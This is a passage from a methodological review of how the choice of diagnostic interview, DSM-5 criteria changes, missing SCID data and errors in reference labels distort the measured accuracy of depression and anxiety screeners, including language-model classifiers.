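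The MINI diagnosed depression more often than the SCID (odds ratio 1.46, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.92), and the excess was similar at all levels of severity. The CIDI and the SCID did not clearly differ for people with average symptom scores (odds ratio 1.19, 0.79 to 1.75), but each additional standard deviation of symptoms multiplied the odds ratio by 0.64 (0.52 to 0.80). Multiplying out the pooled estimates gives the following odds ratios at different PHQ-9 scores.

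| PHQ-9 score | MINI compared with SCID | CIDI compared with SCID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 1.86 |
| 5 (average) | 1.45 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 1.31 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 1.24 | 0.31 |

Suppose the SCID would diagnose depression in 20 of every 100 people who score 10, and in 75 of every 100 who score 21. At a score of 10, the MINI would diagnose about 26 and the CIDI about 16. At 21, the MINI would diagnose 79 and the CIDI 48. The CIDI would therefore diagnose fewer people than the SCID at both scores, and the difference would be much larger at 21.

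Wu and colleagues trace both patterns to how the interviews work. The MINI's developers meant it to be over-inclusive, so that a quick interview would rarely miss a case. The CIDI asks about symptoms over the past year or a lifetime, then uses a single question to establish whether they are present now. The SCID and the MINI ask directly about a recent two-week period. The CIDI also has complicated branching and scoring rules. If these produce errors at random, they will add false cases among the many people with mild symptoms and remove true cases among people with severe symptoms.

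The pattern was less clear among women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. *Comparison of major depression diagnostic classification probability* (Levis, McMillan and colleagues, 2019) analysed 46 studies of these women, using Edinburgh scores to measure severity. The MINI diagnosed depression about as often as the SCID (odds ratio 0.91), but the confidence interval was wide, from 0.43 to 1.94. The odds of a diagnosis rose less steeply with severity under both the CIDI and the MINI than under the SCID. Only three studies used the CIDI, and one of those had a single case of depression, so the comparison with it was especially imprecise.

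All these analyses compare different people in different studies. If researchers tended to choose the MINI for groups in which depression was more common than the questionnaires suggest, the MINI would appear to over-diagnose. Adjusting for age, country and setting removes only part of this problem. The collaboration also couldn't obtain every dataset. For example, 47 of the 116 eligible studies that used the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale are missing.

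The odds ratios also cannot show which interview is right, because the same odds ratio would appear if the SCID missed cases that the MINI found. Wu and colleagues prefer the SCID because its design follows clinical diagnosis most closely. This argument is reasonable, and the MINI developers' own description of their instrument supports it.

*Clinical reappraisal of the composite international diagnostic interview version 3.3* compares the CIDI and the SCID in the same participants in Qatar. It reports that 10.4% had a lifetime major depressive episode according to the CIDI and 14.7% according to the SCID. The CIDI identified only 35.1% of the people the SCID diagnosed. The researchers then lowered the CIDI's symptom thresholds until the totals nearly matched, at 14.5% and 14.7%, but the CIDI still identified only 51.5% of the SCID cases. In a group of 1,000 people, each interview would then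 diagnose about 146, but only 76 people would receive the diagnosis from both.

These were lifetime diagnoses, which depend on memory, so the interviews might agree better about current depression. Still, the result shows that two interviews can produce the same prevalence while diagnosing largely different people. After the adjustment, a survey could use either interview to estimate how common depression is, but a developer's choice of interview would change most of the people labeled depressed in the data used to train or test a screener.

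### What the choice of interview does to the PHQ-9

A screener's measured accuracy depends on which interview supplies the labels. The table below applies the pooled odds ratios to a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who complete the PHQ-9. The questionnaire flags 250 of them at the usual cut-off of 10, and the SCID diagnoses 120. These proportions match the 25% and 12% in an analysis of 44 studies described in *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* (Lyubenova, Neupane and colleagues, 2020), but the distribution of SCID cases across PHQ-9 scores is invented.

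| PHQ-9 score | People | SCID cases | MINI cases | CIDI cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 500 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 5–9 | 250 | 15 | 21 | 15 |
| 10–14 | 140 | 35 | 44 | 25 |
| 15–19 | 70 | 35 | 39 | 21 |
| 20–27 | 40 | 30 | 31 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 142 | 87 |
| **PHQ-9 sensitivity** | | 83% | 80% | 74% |
| **PHQ-9 specificity** | | 83% | 84% | 80% |
| **Positive predictive value** | | 40% | 46% | 26% |

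The PHQ-9 answers are the same in all three columns, but sensitivity is nine percentage points lower against the CIDI than against the SCID, because the CIDI yields many fewer diagnoses among high scorers and nearly as many among people below the cut-off. Switching to the MINI makes little difference to sensitivity and specificity. It adds 14 cases among people who screen positive and eight among those who screen negative, so the main effect is that more of the people who screen positive have a diagnosis.

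The exact figures would change with a different group, or with other odds ratios within the confidence intervals. The direction of the CIDI effect is more dependable, and Wu and colleagues cite three earlier analyses that found that the accuracy of depression questionnaires differed between reference standards. A new screener that reaches 80% sensitivity against the CIDI may therefore be better than one that reaches 83% against the SCID. To compare two screeners fairly, researchers need to test them against the same interview, preferably on the same people.

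### Prevalence by questionnaire and by SCID

Replacing an interview with a questionnaire makes a larger difference than switching between interviews. In the invented group, the MINI diagnoses about a fifth more people than the SCID, while the PHQ-9 flags more than twice as many. Researchers often report the share of people above a questionnaire's cut-off as the prevalence of depression. Lyubenova and colleagues found that, of 53 recent studies of depression in pregnancy or after birth, 26 did this with the Edinburgh scale and only six used a diagnostic interview.

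To measure the effect, the team used 29 studies in which 7,315 women completed the Edinburgh scale and had a SCID interview. The pooled prevalence of major depression based on the SCID was 9.0%.

| Edinburgh cut-off | Pooled share of women at or above it |
|---|---|
| 9 | 27.8% |
| 10 | 22.2% |
| 13 | 11.5% |
| 14 | 9.0% |

Most researchers who report prevalence from the scale use a cut-off of 10 or 13. A cut-off of 10 gives more than twice the prevalence found with the SCID. A cut-off of 14 matches the SCID exactly on average, but not in individual studies. In a Peruvian study, 24.5% of women scored 14 or more, but only 6.2% had depression according to the SCID. In a Vietnamese study, 2.2% scored 14 or more and 14.5% had depression according to the SCID. Lyubenova and colleagues estimate that in a new study the scale's figure could be anywhere from 14 percentage points below the SCID's to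 12 points above it.

The team attributes this variation to the scale and recommends that researchers use interviews to estimate prevalence. But part of the variation could come from the SCID. Women in Peru and Vietnam may understand the questionnaire differently, but interviewers in the two countries may also differ in how much distress they require before they count a symptom. When the two methods conflict, the totals from a single study aren't enough to tell which method is out of line with other countries. To find out, two SCID interviewers from different teams would have to rate the same recordings, as the psychiatrists in the US–UK project did.

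### How DSM-5 changed who counts as a case

Labels can also differ because the definition of a disorder has changed. An interviewer using the SCID for DSM-IV and one using the SCID-5 may hear identical answers and reach different diagnoses, each correct under its own edition of the DSM. Training interviewers better won't remove this difference.

For major depression, the main change was that DSM-5 dropped the two-month bereavement rule, though it still warns clinicians to distinguish grief from depression. The old rule made exceptions for people who were severely impaired, suicidal, psychotic, visibly slowed or preoccupied with feeling worthless. A woman whose husband died six weeks ago might have low mood, no interest in anything, little appetite, insomnia and poor concentration, and be in great distress but still manage to work. She would probably not have major depression under DSM-IV,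 but she could under DSM-5. If a screener flagged her, the result would probably count as a false positive in an older study but could count as a true positive in a newer one.

This change can only add cases. It affects few people in most samples, because it applies only to those who are recently bereaved, meet all the other criteria and fall under none of the old exceptions. It would matter more in a study of widows or hospice families.

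The criteria for PTSD changed in several places at once.

| Requirement | DSM-IV | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction during the event | Intense fear, helplessness or horror | None |
| Re-experiencing the event | At least 1 of 5 symptoms | At least 1 of 5 |
| Avoiding reminders | No separate requirement | At least 1 of 2 |
| Numbing and negative thoughts or moods | At least 3 of 7, counting avoidance | At least 2 of 7 |
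| Arousal, such as being easily startled | At least 2 of 5 | At least 2 of 6 |

Because of these changes, some people gain a PTSD diagnosis and others lose it. A paramedic who stayed calm at a terrible accident and developed every symptom later could not have PTSD under DSM-IV, but could under DSM-5. Someone who feels detached, emotionally numb and uninterested in life, but doesn't avoid reminders of the event, could meet the DSM-IV criteria and fail the DSM-5 ones. DSM-5 also narrowed the list of qualifying events, so learning that a close relative has died suddenly of natural causes, which could qualify under DSM-IV, no longer does. A sample could therefore have the same prevalence under both editions even though many individuals' diagnoses differ.

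DSM-5 also moved OCD and PTSD out of the anxiety disorders and into new groups. This changes who is labelled as having "an anxiety disorder", but not who has OCD. In Shabani and colleagues' sample, the psychiatrists diagnosed an anxiety disorder in 19 patients and OCD in 34. Under DSM-IV's grouping, up to 53 patients would have had an anxiety disorder, almost three times as many. A model trained on DSM-IV labels to detect anxiety disorders would flag people with OCD. If it were then tested against DSM-5 labels, each of those flags would be counted as an error unless the person also had an anxiety disorder.

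Researchers who need large samples often pool data from both editions. The DEPRESSD analyses accept studies based on any edition of the DSM or on the World Health Organization's classification. Pooling probably does little harm for major depression, because the nine symptoms barely changed. But if studies with one interview tended to use a newer edition than studies with another, the edition could explain a small part of the difference between the interviews.

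Pooling is riskier for PTSD and for broad categories such as anxiety. Researchers can avoid the regrouping problem by labelling each disorder separately and building the broader categories afterwards. They may also be able to relabel bereaved people if the original interviewers recorded the date of the death and the symptoms that counted as exceptions. They can't fully convert old PTSD diagnoses to the new definition, because DSM-5 added symptoms, such as reckless behaviour and distorted blame of oneself or others, that an interviewer following DSM-IV had no reason to ask about.

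## Missing, skipped and inapplicable items

SCID records have gaps even when the interviewer uses the right edition and makes no mistakes. The interviewer rated all nine depression symptoms for the truck driver, but would rate only low mood and loss of interest for someone who had neither. A blank can mean that a disorder is absent, unknown, or occasionally present. Researchers testing a screener must assign a label to each blank or exclude the person, and that choice can change the screener's measured sensitivity by ten percentage points.

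### The codes on the form

In the research version of the SCID-5, the interviewer rates each criterion during the interview and each diagnosis afterwards, on the summary sheet. Both ratings use the same four codes, with slightly different meanings.

| Code | Symptom | True-or-false criterion | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ? | Not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information to rule it in or out |
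| 1 | Absent | False | Absent, with few or no features |
| 2 | Just short of the threshold | Not used | Full criteria not quite met |
| 3 | At or above the threshold | True | Full criteria met |

True-or-false criteria include exclusions, such as the rule that no illness or substance caused the depression, and counts, such as the requirement of at least five symptoms.

First and colleagues set no explicit rule for rating a diagnosis as subthreshold. They give the example of someone with both core symptoms of depression but only two of the others, and leave other cases to clinical judgement. For some disorders, including adult ADHD, the summary sheet in First, Williams and colleagues (2015), *Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 Disorders*, has no subthreshold column. For those disorders, researchers can't use the sheet alone to keep people with subthreshold symptoms out of a comparison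 group.

The clinician version uses a minus sign for both code 1 and code 2, and YES or NO for the true-or-false criteria. The Rehab Measures Database lists no code for inadequate information for this version. In its data files, a symptom the interviewer couldn't judge may therefore look the same as one the interviewer ruled out.

On the SCID form, 1 means absent, but in most research datasets 1 means present and 0 means absent. Anyone who merges the two kinds of file without converting the codes will count healthy people as cases.

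### Why a box is empty

There are five common reasons for a missing value, and they have different consequences for the label.

| Reason | Example | Diagnosis | Unrated symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip after a failed criterion | Neither core symptom of depression | Absent | Unknown |
| Inadequate information | Unclear whether a drug caused the depression | Usually unknown | Unknown |
| Module never given | Study leaves out eating disorders | Unknown | Unknown |
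| Criterion that cannot apply | No traumatic event, so no PTSD | Absent | Not applicable |
| Code in the data file | 999 | Depends on the reason for the code | Depends on the reason for the code |

**Skips.** Interviewers leave a module when the person can no longer meet the criteria. For example, if someone's fear of crowds and public transport has clearly not lasted long enough for agoraphobia, the interviewer rates that criterion as 1 and goes straight to social anxiety disorder. The diagnosis is absent if the rating was right. First and colleagues warn that the rating may be wrong, because people who have learned that a "yes" brings more questions may answer "no" to finish sooner. The research version therefore has optional screening questions near the beginning, before people can learn this. A "no" there lets the interviewer skip the disorder later. If the answer is unclear, the interviewer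 leaves the screening box blank and asks again later, so an analyst who fills those blanks with "no" will record an answer the person never gave.

Interviewers skip some questions because of a positive answer. Once they identify a current depressive episode, they don't need to ask about past ones, so the past-episode pages are blank for everyone with current depression. Filling those blanks with "absent" and then using them as lifetime labels would misclassify these people as healthy controls.

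Analysts also need the exact form that the interviewers used. Williams and colleagues (2015) modified the *Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 Disorders* for the Mental Illness Calibration Study, and their depression questions cover the past year instead of the past month. One skip instruction in their version appears to be a misprint. Under it, the interviewer leaves the depression module if *both* core symptoms are rated 3, so the people most likely to be depressed would miss the remaining questions. A programmer converting the form into software might not notice the error, though a trained interviewer probably would.

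An empty section may also be an oversight. First and colleagues tell interviewers never to leave a section blank just because they feel sure it doesn't apply. At a minimum, the interviewer should tick a box to mark the skip as intentional. The tick has its own field in the data file, so analysts can tell deliberate skips from oversights if the researchers kept that field.

A question mark means the interviewer has inadequate information to rate an item. It may be temporary. An interviewer might use it for a man who denies hearing voices but seems to be talking to someone, then replace it after reading his clinical notes. Sometimes nobody can supply the answer, as when a woman can't remember how she slept during a depression ten years ago. First and colleagues count a symptom with an unresolved question mark as not met.

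This rule can hide uncertainty. If the woman has five other symptoms rated 3, including a core symptom, her sleep does not affect whether she meets the symptom count. If she has four, the rule puts her one symptom below the threshold, although she may well have had five, and her label will be "absent" with no sign of the doubt. Researchers who keep the individual ratings can find such people by counting the symptoms twice, once with question marks as absent and once with them as present. If only the second count reaches the threshold, the diagnosis is unknown.

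A question mark on an exclusion or essential duration criterion can leave the whole diagnosis in doubt, and the summary sheet has a code for that. For example, a man may have become depressed soon after he started taking steroids, and the interviewer can't tell whether the drug caused the depression. Coding the diagnosis as "absent" would treat the drug as the proven cause.

Researchers can remove disorders from the research version of the interview, and some disorders, such as separation anxiety disorder, are optional from the start. If nobody received a module, the study has no labels for that disorder. It is a greater problem if only some people received it. Trauma comes in the last module, and the interview takes longest with people who have complicated histories. If interviewers sometimes run out of time, PTSD labels will be missing most often for people with many other disorders, who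 are also more likely than average to have PTSD.

**Criteria that cannot apply.** PTSD requires a traumatic event, so someone who has never experienced one doesn't have PTSD. The label "absent" is correct, but including these people can inflate a screener's specificity. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people have experienced a traumatic event, and 100 of those 600 have PTSD. The screener clears 350 of the 500 exposed people without PTSD, a specificity of 70%, and 380 of the 400 unexposed people. Its overall specificity is 730 of 900, or 81%. The 81% figure is relevant for a survey of the general public, but a clinic for accident survivors needs the 70% figure.

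Researchers often enter a number such as 999 in the data file for a missing value because no real rating could be that high. The number doesn't show whether the person refused, the interviewer ran out of time or someone lost the form. The SCID's summary sheet has special codes too. For the principal diagnosis, 00 means no current disorder and 99 means unknown. On its scale of social and occupational functioning, which runs from 1 to 100, 0 means inadequate information. An analyst who averages the scores without removing the zeros will count those people as functioning worse than someone who can't keep themselves clean or safe.

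A good codebook prevents most of these errors. *Section 2 Screener*, part of the codebook for a psychiatric interview about children, specifies when each question appears. For example, the question of whether a child worried more than others of the same age appears only after a "yes" to an earlier item. The answers are 0 for no, 1 for yes and 9 for unknown. An analyst can therefore distinguish a question that was not asked from one whose answer was unknown.

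### Why a skipped symptom is not a zero

Symptoms may be present even when the interviewer skips them because the diagnosis is already ruled out. For example, a nurse on night shifts might sleep badly, feel exhausted and have trouble concentrating, but be cheerful and enjoy her life. The interviewer rates both core symptoms 1 (absent), correctly rules out current depression, and moves on without asking about the other seven symptoms. If an analyst enters those seven as absent, her severity score will be 9, the lowest possible, when full questioning might have produced a 15. The study will also count a language model's answer as a false positive if the model reads a conversation with her and correctly reports insomnia.

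Entering zeros for skipped questions also makes symptoms appear more closely related than they are. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people have a core symptom and therefore answer every question. Insomnia affects 60% of them and 20% of the other 700. Fatigue has the same rates, and the two symptoms are unrelated within each group.

| Treatment of skipped symptoms | People analysed | Share with insomnia | Correlation between insomnia and fatigue |
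|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewers ask everyone | 1,000 | 32% | 0.15 |
| Analysts enter "absent" | 1,000 | 18% | 0.51 |
| Analysts use only the people asked | 300 | 60% | 0.00 |

The false correlation of 0.51 arises because the same 700 people have a zero for both symptoms. This correlation would also raise Cronbach's alpha. Leaving skipped items blank avoids invented answers, but the results then describe only people with a core symptom.

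The way skipped items are scored affects the case for replacing diagnoses with severity scores. *Reliability and validity of severity dimensions of psychopathology* reports high alphas from an adapted interview. Scoring skipped items as zero could produce high alphas on its own, so anyone who wants to repeat the result with ordinary SCID records needs to know how the adapted interview handled skips.

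Statistical estimates can't easily fill these blanks, because nobody without a core symptom has answered the later questions. The dependable solution is to ask everyone about all nine symptoms, as Riskind and colleagues did in their reliability study. A cheaper one is to also give everyone the PHQ-9, which at least provides self-reported symptoms for people who skipped the module.

For social anxiety disorder, the interviewer checks all ten criteria over the person's lifetime but only three of them for the past six months. Those three are enough to establish a current diagnosis, but not to rate the current severity of the other seven.

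### Labels that combine several disorders

Many studies test whether a screener can detect "any anxiety disorder". One positive component is enough to make such a label positive, whatever is missing elsewhere. A negative label needs every component to be negative. With four disorders, the rule works like this:

| Known results | Missing results | Combined label |
|---|---|---|
| At least one present | Any number | Present |
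| All four absent | None | Absent |
| None present | One or more | Unknown |

Software doesn't always follow this rule. In the statistical language R, combining "false" and "missing" with the "or" operator correctly gives "missing". But a common shortcut takes the highest value among the components and ignores any blanks, so three zeros and a blank give zero instead of "missing". If nobody has converted the missing-data code 999 to a blank, a single 999 makes the result 999, whatever the other values are.

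The rule gives each person the right label, but dropping everyone it marks as unknown can bias the study. Suppose that 27% of 1,000 people have an anxiety disorder under a definition that includes OCD, and that 2% have OCD alone. The OCD result is missing for 100 people, chosen at random. Of these, 25 are positive anyway because they have another anxiety disorder, and the other 75 are unknown. Dropping those 75 removes 73 negative people and only 2 positive ones, so the apparent prevalence rises from 27% to 29% (268 of 925).

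Counting the 75 as absent gives 26.8%, which is closer to the truth, because only two of them have OCD. The error would be larger if the missing disorder were common or if many people lacked several components. Dropping all 100 people with an incomplete record, including the 25 known positives, gives the correct 27% because the gaps are random. But it discards good labels and doesn't help when the gaps are related to the disorder.

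### What the choice does to a screener's accuracy

Suppose that researchers test a depression screener on 1,000 people and can't establish a diagnosis for 100 of them.

| | Present | Absent | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener flags | 160 | 140 | 50 | 350 |
| Screener clears | 40 | 560 | 50 | 650 |
| Total | 200 | 700 | 100 | 1,000 |

They could count the unknown labels as absent, drop them or count them as present.

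| Treatment of unknown labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as absent | 160/200 = 80% | 610/800 = 76% | 160/350 = 46% |
| Drop | 160/200 = 80% | 560/700 = 80% | 160/300 = 53% |
| Count as present | 210/300 = 70% | 560/700 = 80% | 210/350 = 60% |

Counting the unknowns as absent adds 50 false positives and lowers specificity, while counting them as present adds 50 missed cases and lowers sensitivity. Few researchers would choose to count unknowns as present, but it can happen by accident. Many programming languages treat any number except zero as true, so code that tests whether a label is "true", instead of whether it equals 1, will count every 999 as a diagnosis.

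Dropping the unknowns also rests on an assumption, because the 80% figures are right for the whole group only if the screener works equally well on the people without a label. It would then flag 80% of the depressed people among them and 20% of the others. It flagged 50 of the 100, so half of them would have to be depressed, compared with 22% of the people with a label. That is possible if depressed people are more likely to abandon the interview, but the researchers would need a reason to believe it.

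#### Bounds

Without assuming anything about the missing labels, the researchers can calculate the screener's best and worst possible results. The best result occurs if, among the people without labels, all 50 whom the screener flagged are depressed and all 50 whom it cleared are not, and the worst occurs if the reverse is true.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 160/250 = 64% | 560/750 = 75% |
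| Best case | 210/250 = 84% | 610/750 = 81% |

The range is wider for sensitivity because fewer people are depressed, so each uncertain label has more influence. With 10% of labels missing, a screener that appears to find 80% of cases could be finding fewer than two-thirds. These bounds account only for the missing labels, not for errors in the 900 known labels or chance variation from sampling 1,000 people.

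#### Multiple imputation

The extreme cases are unlikely, and researchers can often narrow the range with other information. In multiple imputation, they build a statistical model that predicts the missing labels from information such as each person's age, other diagnoses, questionnaire scores and any ratings made before the interview stopped. The model assigns each person a probability of having the disorder. The researchers fill in the missing labels at random according to those probabilities, calculate the screener's accuracy, and repeat the process many times. The average accuracy across rounds is the estimate, and the variation between rounds adds to its margin of error.

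In the example, the simplest model uses only the screener's result. Among people with a label, 53% of those flagged and 7% of those cleared are depressed. Applying these rates to people without a label adds about 27 depressed people among the 50 flagged and three among the 50 cleared. Sensitivity is then about 81% and specificity 79%.

Leaving the screener's result out of the model that predicts missing labels creates a bias against the screener, though including it may seem circular because those labels are used to evaluate the screener. Without it, the model would give flagged and cleared people the same 22% chance of depression, as if the screener were useless for anyone without a label, and sensitivity and specificity would both come out at 77%.

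Imputation assumes that people with missing labels resemble those with complete ones after the model accounts for the known information. This assumption fails if people stop the interview because of symptoms that nobody recorded. Researchers can calculate how badly it would have to fail to change their conclusion, and readers can judge whether that is plausible. In the example, if 27 of the flagged unknowns are depressed, sensitivity falls below 75% only if at least 23 of the 50 cleared unknowns are also depressed. That is 46%, compared with 7% among cleared people who have a label.

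### The labels in the Kent State data

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) had language models read interviews in which 555 adults talked about stressful experiences, and compared the models' answers with SCID diagnoses. The data file uses 0 for absent and 1 for present, and the researchers treated 999 as missing, which avoids the worst of the errors above.

They counted an anxiety disorder as present if a person had generalised anxiety disorder, social anxiety disorder, panic disorder or OCD. Unlike DSM-5's anxiety disorders category, this label includes OCD and leaves out specific phobia. They call their depression label major depressive disorder, but it comes from a variable for major depressive episodes. If that variable records every episode, someone with bipolar disorder who is currently depressed would count as positive.

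Zhu and colleagues give no rule for a person coded 999 for one of the four anxiety disorders and 0 for the others. An appendix gives some clues about how many labels are missing, because it lists the number of people in each statistical analysis. Readers can also check the reported percentages against possible denominators.

| Label | People positive | Reported share | People in the appendix analyses | Denominators that fit the share |
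|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any anxiety disorder | 150 | 27.0% | 555 | 555 |
| Depression | 81 | 14.6% | 555 | 553, 554 or 555 |
| PTSD | 125 | 22.5% | 554 | 555 |
| Any current disorder | 286 | 51.7% | 553 | 553 |

Dividing 286 by 555 gives 51.5%, not the reported 51.7%. Most likely, the researchers left out two people who had no usable label for "any current disorder". The paper doesn't give the number of missing labels, but the appendix includes 553 people, which supports this inference. One PTSD label also seems to be missing, but the PTSD percentage fits the full 555, so that calculation may have counted the unlabelled person as not having PTSD.

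Few PTSD labels are missing, so the researchers can't have used 999 for everyone without a traumatic event unless almost all participants had experienced one. They probably recorded PTSD as absent for people without a traumatic event, which is correct.

Two missing labels among 555 can change a model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The appendix shows no missing values for the anxiety label, which makes that label harder to assess. Either all 555 people had complete results for all four disorders, or the calculation turned some incomplete records into "absent", as the highest-value shortcut would.

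An earlier paper from the group, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*, appears to use the same interviews. It gives the sample size as 553 in the abstract and 555 in the data description. Its participant table lists 278 men and 275 women, but its text reports 278 women, 277 men and one person of unreported sex, for a total of 556. The age groups in the 2026 paper also add up to 553, so 553 might originally have been the number of people with complete personal details. This possibility is another reason to treat the explanation of the 51.7% as provisional.

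Small gaps matter more in the 2025 paper because the researchers trained some models on 80% of the participants and tested them on the other 20%, or about 111 people. If the test group resembled the whole sample, it contained about 16 people with depression. Each wrong or missing label among them would change sensitivity by about six percentage points.

The 2026 paper refers readers to documentation on OSF, a public archive for research materials. A codebook there could settle most of these questions by listing the number of 999s for each disorder, the reasons for them and the rule for incomplete anxiety records.

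### What a study should report

The most useful addition to a screener study is a column for unknown diagnoses in its main results table, as in the example above. Readers can use the two numbers in that column to calculate the bounds themselves, however the researchers handled the unknown diagnoses. Studies of several disorders need a separate table for each, because a person may have a clear depression label but no PTSD label.

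Researchers should report which version of the SCID they used, which modules they removed and whether interviewers followed the skip rules. They should also give the reasons for missing labels, since ten labels missing because people moved away are less worrying than ten missing because people became too distressed to continue. For a combined label, they should list the disorders it includes and explain how they handled cases where the diagnosis for one of them was missing. If they publish the data, separate codes for "skipped", "not enough information", "not given" and "not applicable" will let other researchers handle these cases differently.

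## How errors in the label change a screener's measured accuracy

Some of the interview's labels are wrong, so a study can mismeasure a screener's accuracy even when every participant has a label. The distortion depends on how often the interview and the screener are wrong, how common the disorder is, and whether the two are wrong about the same people.

### When the errors are unrelated

Suppose researchers test a screener on 20,000 people, 15% of whom are depressed. The interview has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and the screener has 90% for both. Their errors are independent, so the screener flags 90% of depressed people and 10% of everyone else, regardless of their interview results.

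| | Actually depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview: present | 2,550 | 850 | 3,400 |
| Of these, screener flags | 2,295 | 85 | 2,380 |
| Interview: absent | 450 | 16,150 | 16,600 |
| Of these, screener clears | 45 | 14,535 | 14,580 |

The researchers see only the last column, from which they calculate a sensitivity of 2,380/3,400, or 70%, and a specificity of 14,580/16,600, or 88%. Of the 1,020 cases the screener appears to have missed, 765 are people who are not depressed. Even a perfect screener would have an apparent sensitivity of only 75% and an apparent specificity of 97%.

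These error rates are invented but plausible. Two interviews with these error rates would agree with a kappa of about 0.58, near the lower end of the range that the 2026 meta-analysis found for individual mental disorders.

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the general formulas. Let p be the prevalence, Se and Sp the screener's true sensitivity and specificity, and Seᵢ and Spᵢ the interview's. Then

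apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × Seᵢ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Spᵢ)] / [p × Seᵢ + (1 − p)(1 − Spᵢ)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − p) × Sp × Spᵢ + p(1 − Se)(1 − Seᵢ)] / [(1 − p) × Spᵢ + p(1 − Seᵢ)]

The denominator of the first formula counts everyone the interview diagnoses, rightly or wrongly. The numerator counts those the screener also flags, who are either depressed people both methods identify correctly or healthy people both misclassify. The second formula does the same for people the interview does not diagnose.

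A simpler way to calculate the loss of sensitivity is to multiply the share of the interview's diagnoses that are false by Youden's index (Se + Sp − 1), which summarizes the screener's accuracy. Here, 850 of the 3,400 diagnoses are false and the index is 0.8, so the loss is 25% × 0.8, or 20 percentage points. The loss of specificity is the share of people without a diagnosis who are depressed, multiplied by the same index. That share is 450 of 16,600, or 2.7%, so the loss is about 2 percentage points.

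The interview's false diagnoses therefore lower the screener's apparent sensitivity, while its missed cases lower the apparent specificity. In this example, the false diagnoses have a larger effect because healthy people far outnumber depressed people, even though the interview wrongly diagnoses only 5% of healthy people and misses 15% of depressed people. The loss is also larger for a more accurate screener.

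In a 1971 study of computer diagnosis for asthma and other lung diseases, treating the physician's diagnosis as correct made the computer's error rates look higher than they were. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) cites the study as an example of this problem.

### How the loss depends on prevalence

When the reference is imperfect, a test's apparent sensitivity and specificity depend on how common the disorder is, although its true sensitivity and specificity should not, as long as the test works equally well in each group of patients. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) called prevalence a variable "of prominent importance" in that case. The next table keeps all four error rates the same and changes only the prevalence.

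| Prevalence | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Perfect screener's apparent sensitivity | Perfect screener's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 89% | 47% | 99% |
| 15% | 70% | 88% | 75% | 97% |
| 30% | 80% | 85% | 88% | 94% |
| 50% | 86% | 79% | 94% | 86% |

This screener's apparent sensitivity would be lower in the general population than in a psychiatric clinic only because more of the interview's diagnoses would be false there. A developer who tested it in both settings might wrongly conclude that it had stopped working. At a prevalence of 5%, more than half of the interview's diagnoses are false, and a perfect screener has a slightly lower apparent sensitivity than the imperfect one. The perfect screener flags none of the people with false diagnoses, while the imperfect one mistakenly flags a tenth of them, and these errors are counted as correct detections.

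Label errors can also distort single-number summaries of accuracy, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between a classifier's results and the labels. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* found that this coefficient could fall almost to zero for a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% when the labels contained errors and one class was very rare.

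Hui and Walter describe Greenberg and Jekel's suggestion to use this pattern by estimating a test's specificity where the disease is rare and its sensitivity where it is common. In the table, that would give a specificity of 89% and a sensitivity of 86%, both close to the true 90%. The method assumes that the screener works equally well in both places, which is doubtful if clinic cases are more severe and easier to detect.

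Comparisons between screeners are more reliable than the individual accuracy figures. If every screener's errors are independent of the interview's and all the screeners are tested on the same people, the interview's errors shrink each one's Youden's index by the same factor, so the ranking by that index stays correct. In the main example, the factor is 0.72. The ranking by sensitivity alone can be wrong, as the perfect screener's result at 5% shows.

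### When the interview and the screener make the same mistakes

Independent errors are unlikely if people who are guarded with an interviewer are also guarded with the screener.

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) analyses this kind of hidden characteristic. If the characteristic divides people into two groups, the amount of shared error depends on the change it makes to one test's sensitivity multiplied by the change it makes to the other's. If guarded people mislead the interviewer but not the screener, the product is zero and the errors stay independent.

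Suppose one in five depressed people is guarded. The interview detects 95% of the open ones and 45% of the guarded ones, while the screener detects 98% and 58%. Overall sensitivity is still 85% for the interview and 90% for the screener. In the main example, this would raise the screener's apparent sensitivity only from 70% to 73%, because guardedness affects which depressed people are missed, and most of the loss came from the interview diagnosing people who were not depressed.

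Shared false positives have a larger effect. Both methods might produce a false positive when a physical illness causes tiredness and poor appetite, or when someone exaggerates their symptoms. The next table shows how measured accuracy changes as the screener repeats a growing share of the interview's false positives and false negatives. The screener's true sensitivity and specificity are 90% in every row.

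| Share of the interview's errors that the screener repeats | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 70% | 88% |
| 30% | 78% | 89% |
| 50% | 85% | 91% |
| 65% | 91% | 92% |

In the last row, the screener looks better than it is. Shared errors always increase agreement with the interview, but they produce an overestimate only when that increase exceeds the loss from independent errors. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a test and a reference that each have 80% sensitivity and specificity, with moderately dependent errors. The test's measured sensitivity is too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of its specificity.

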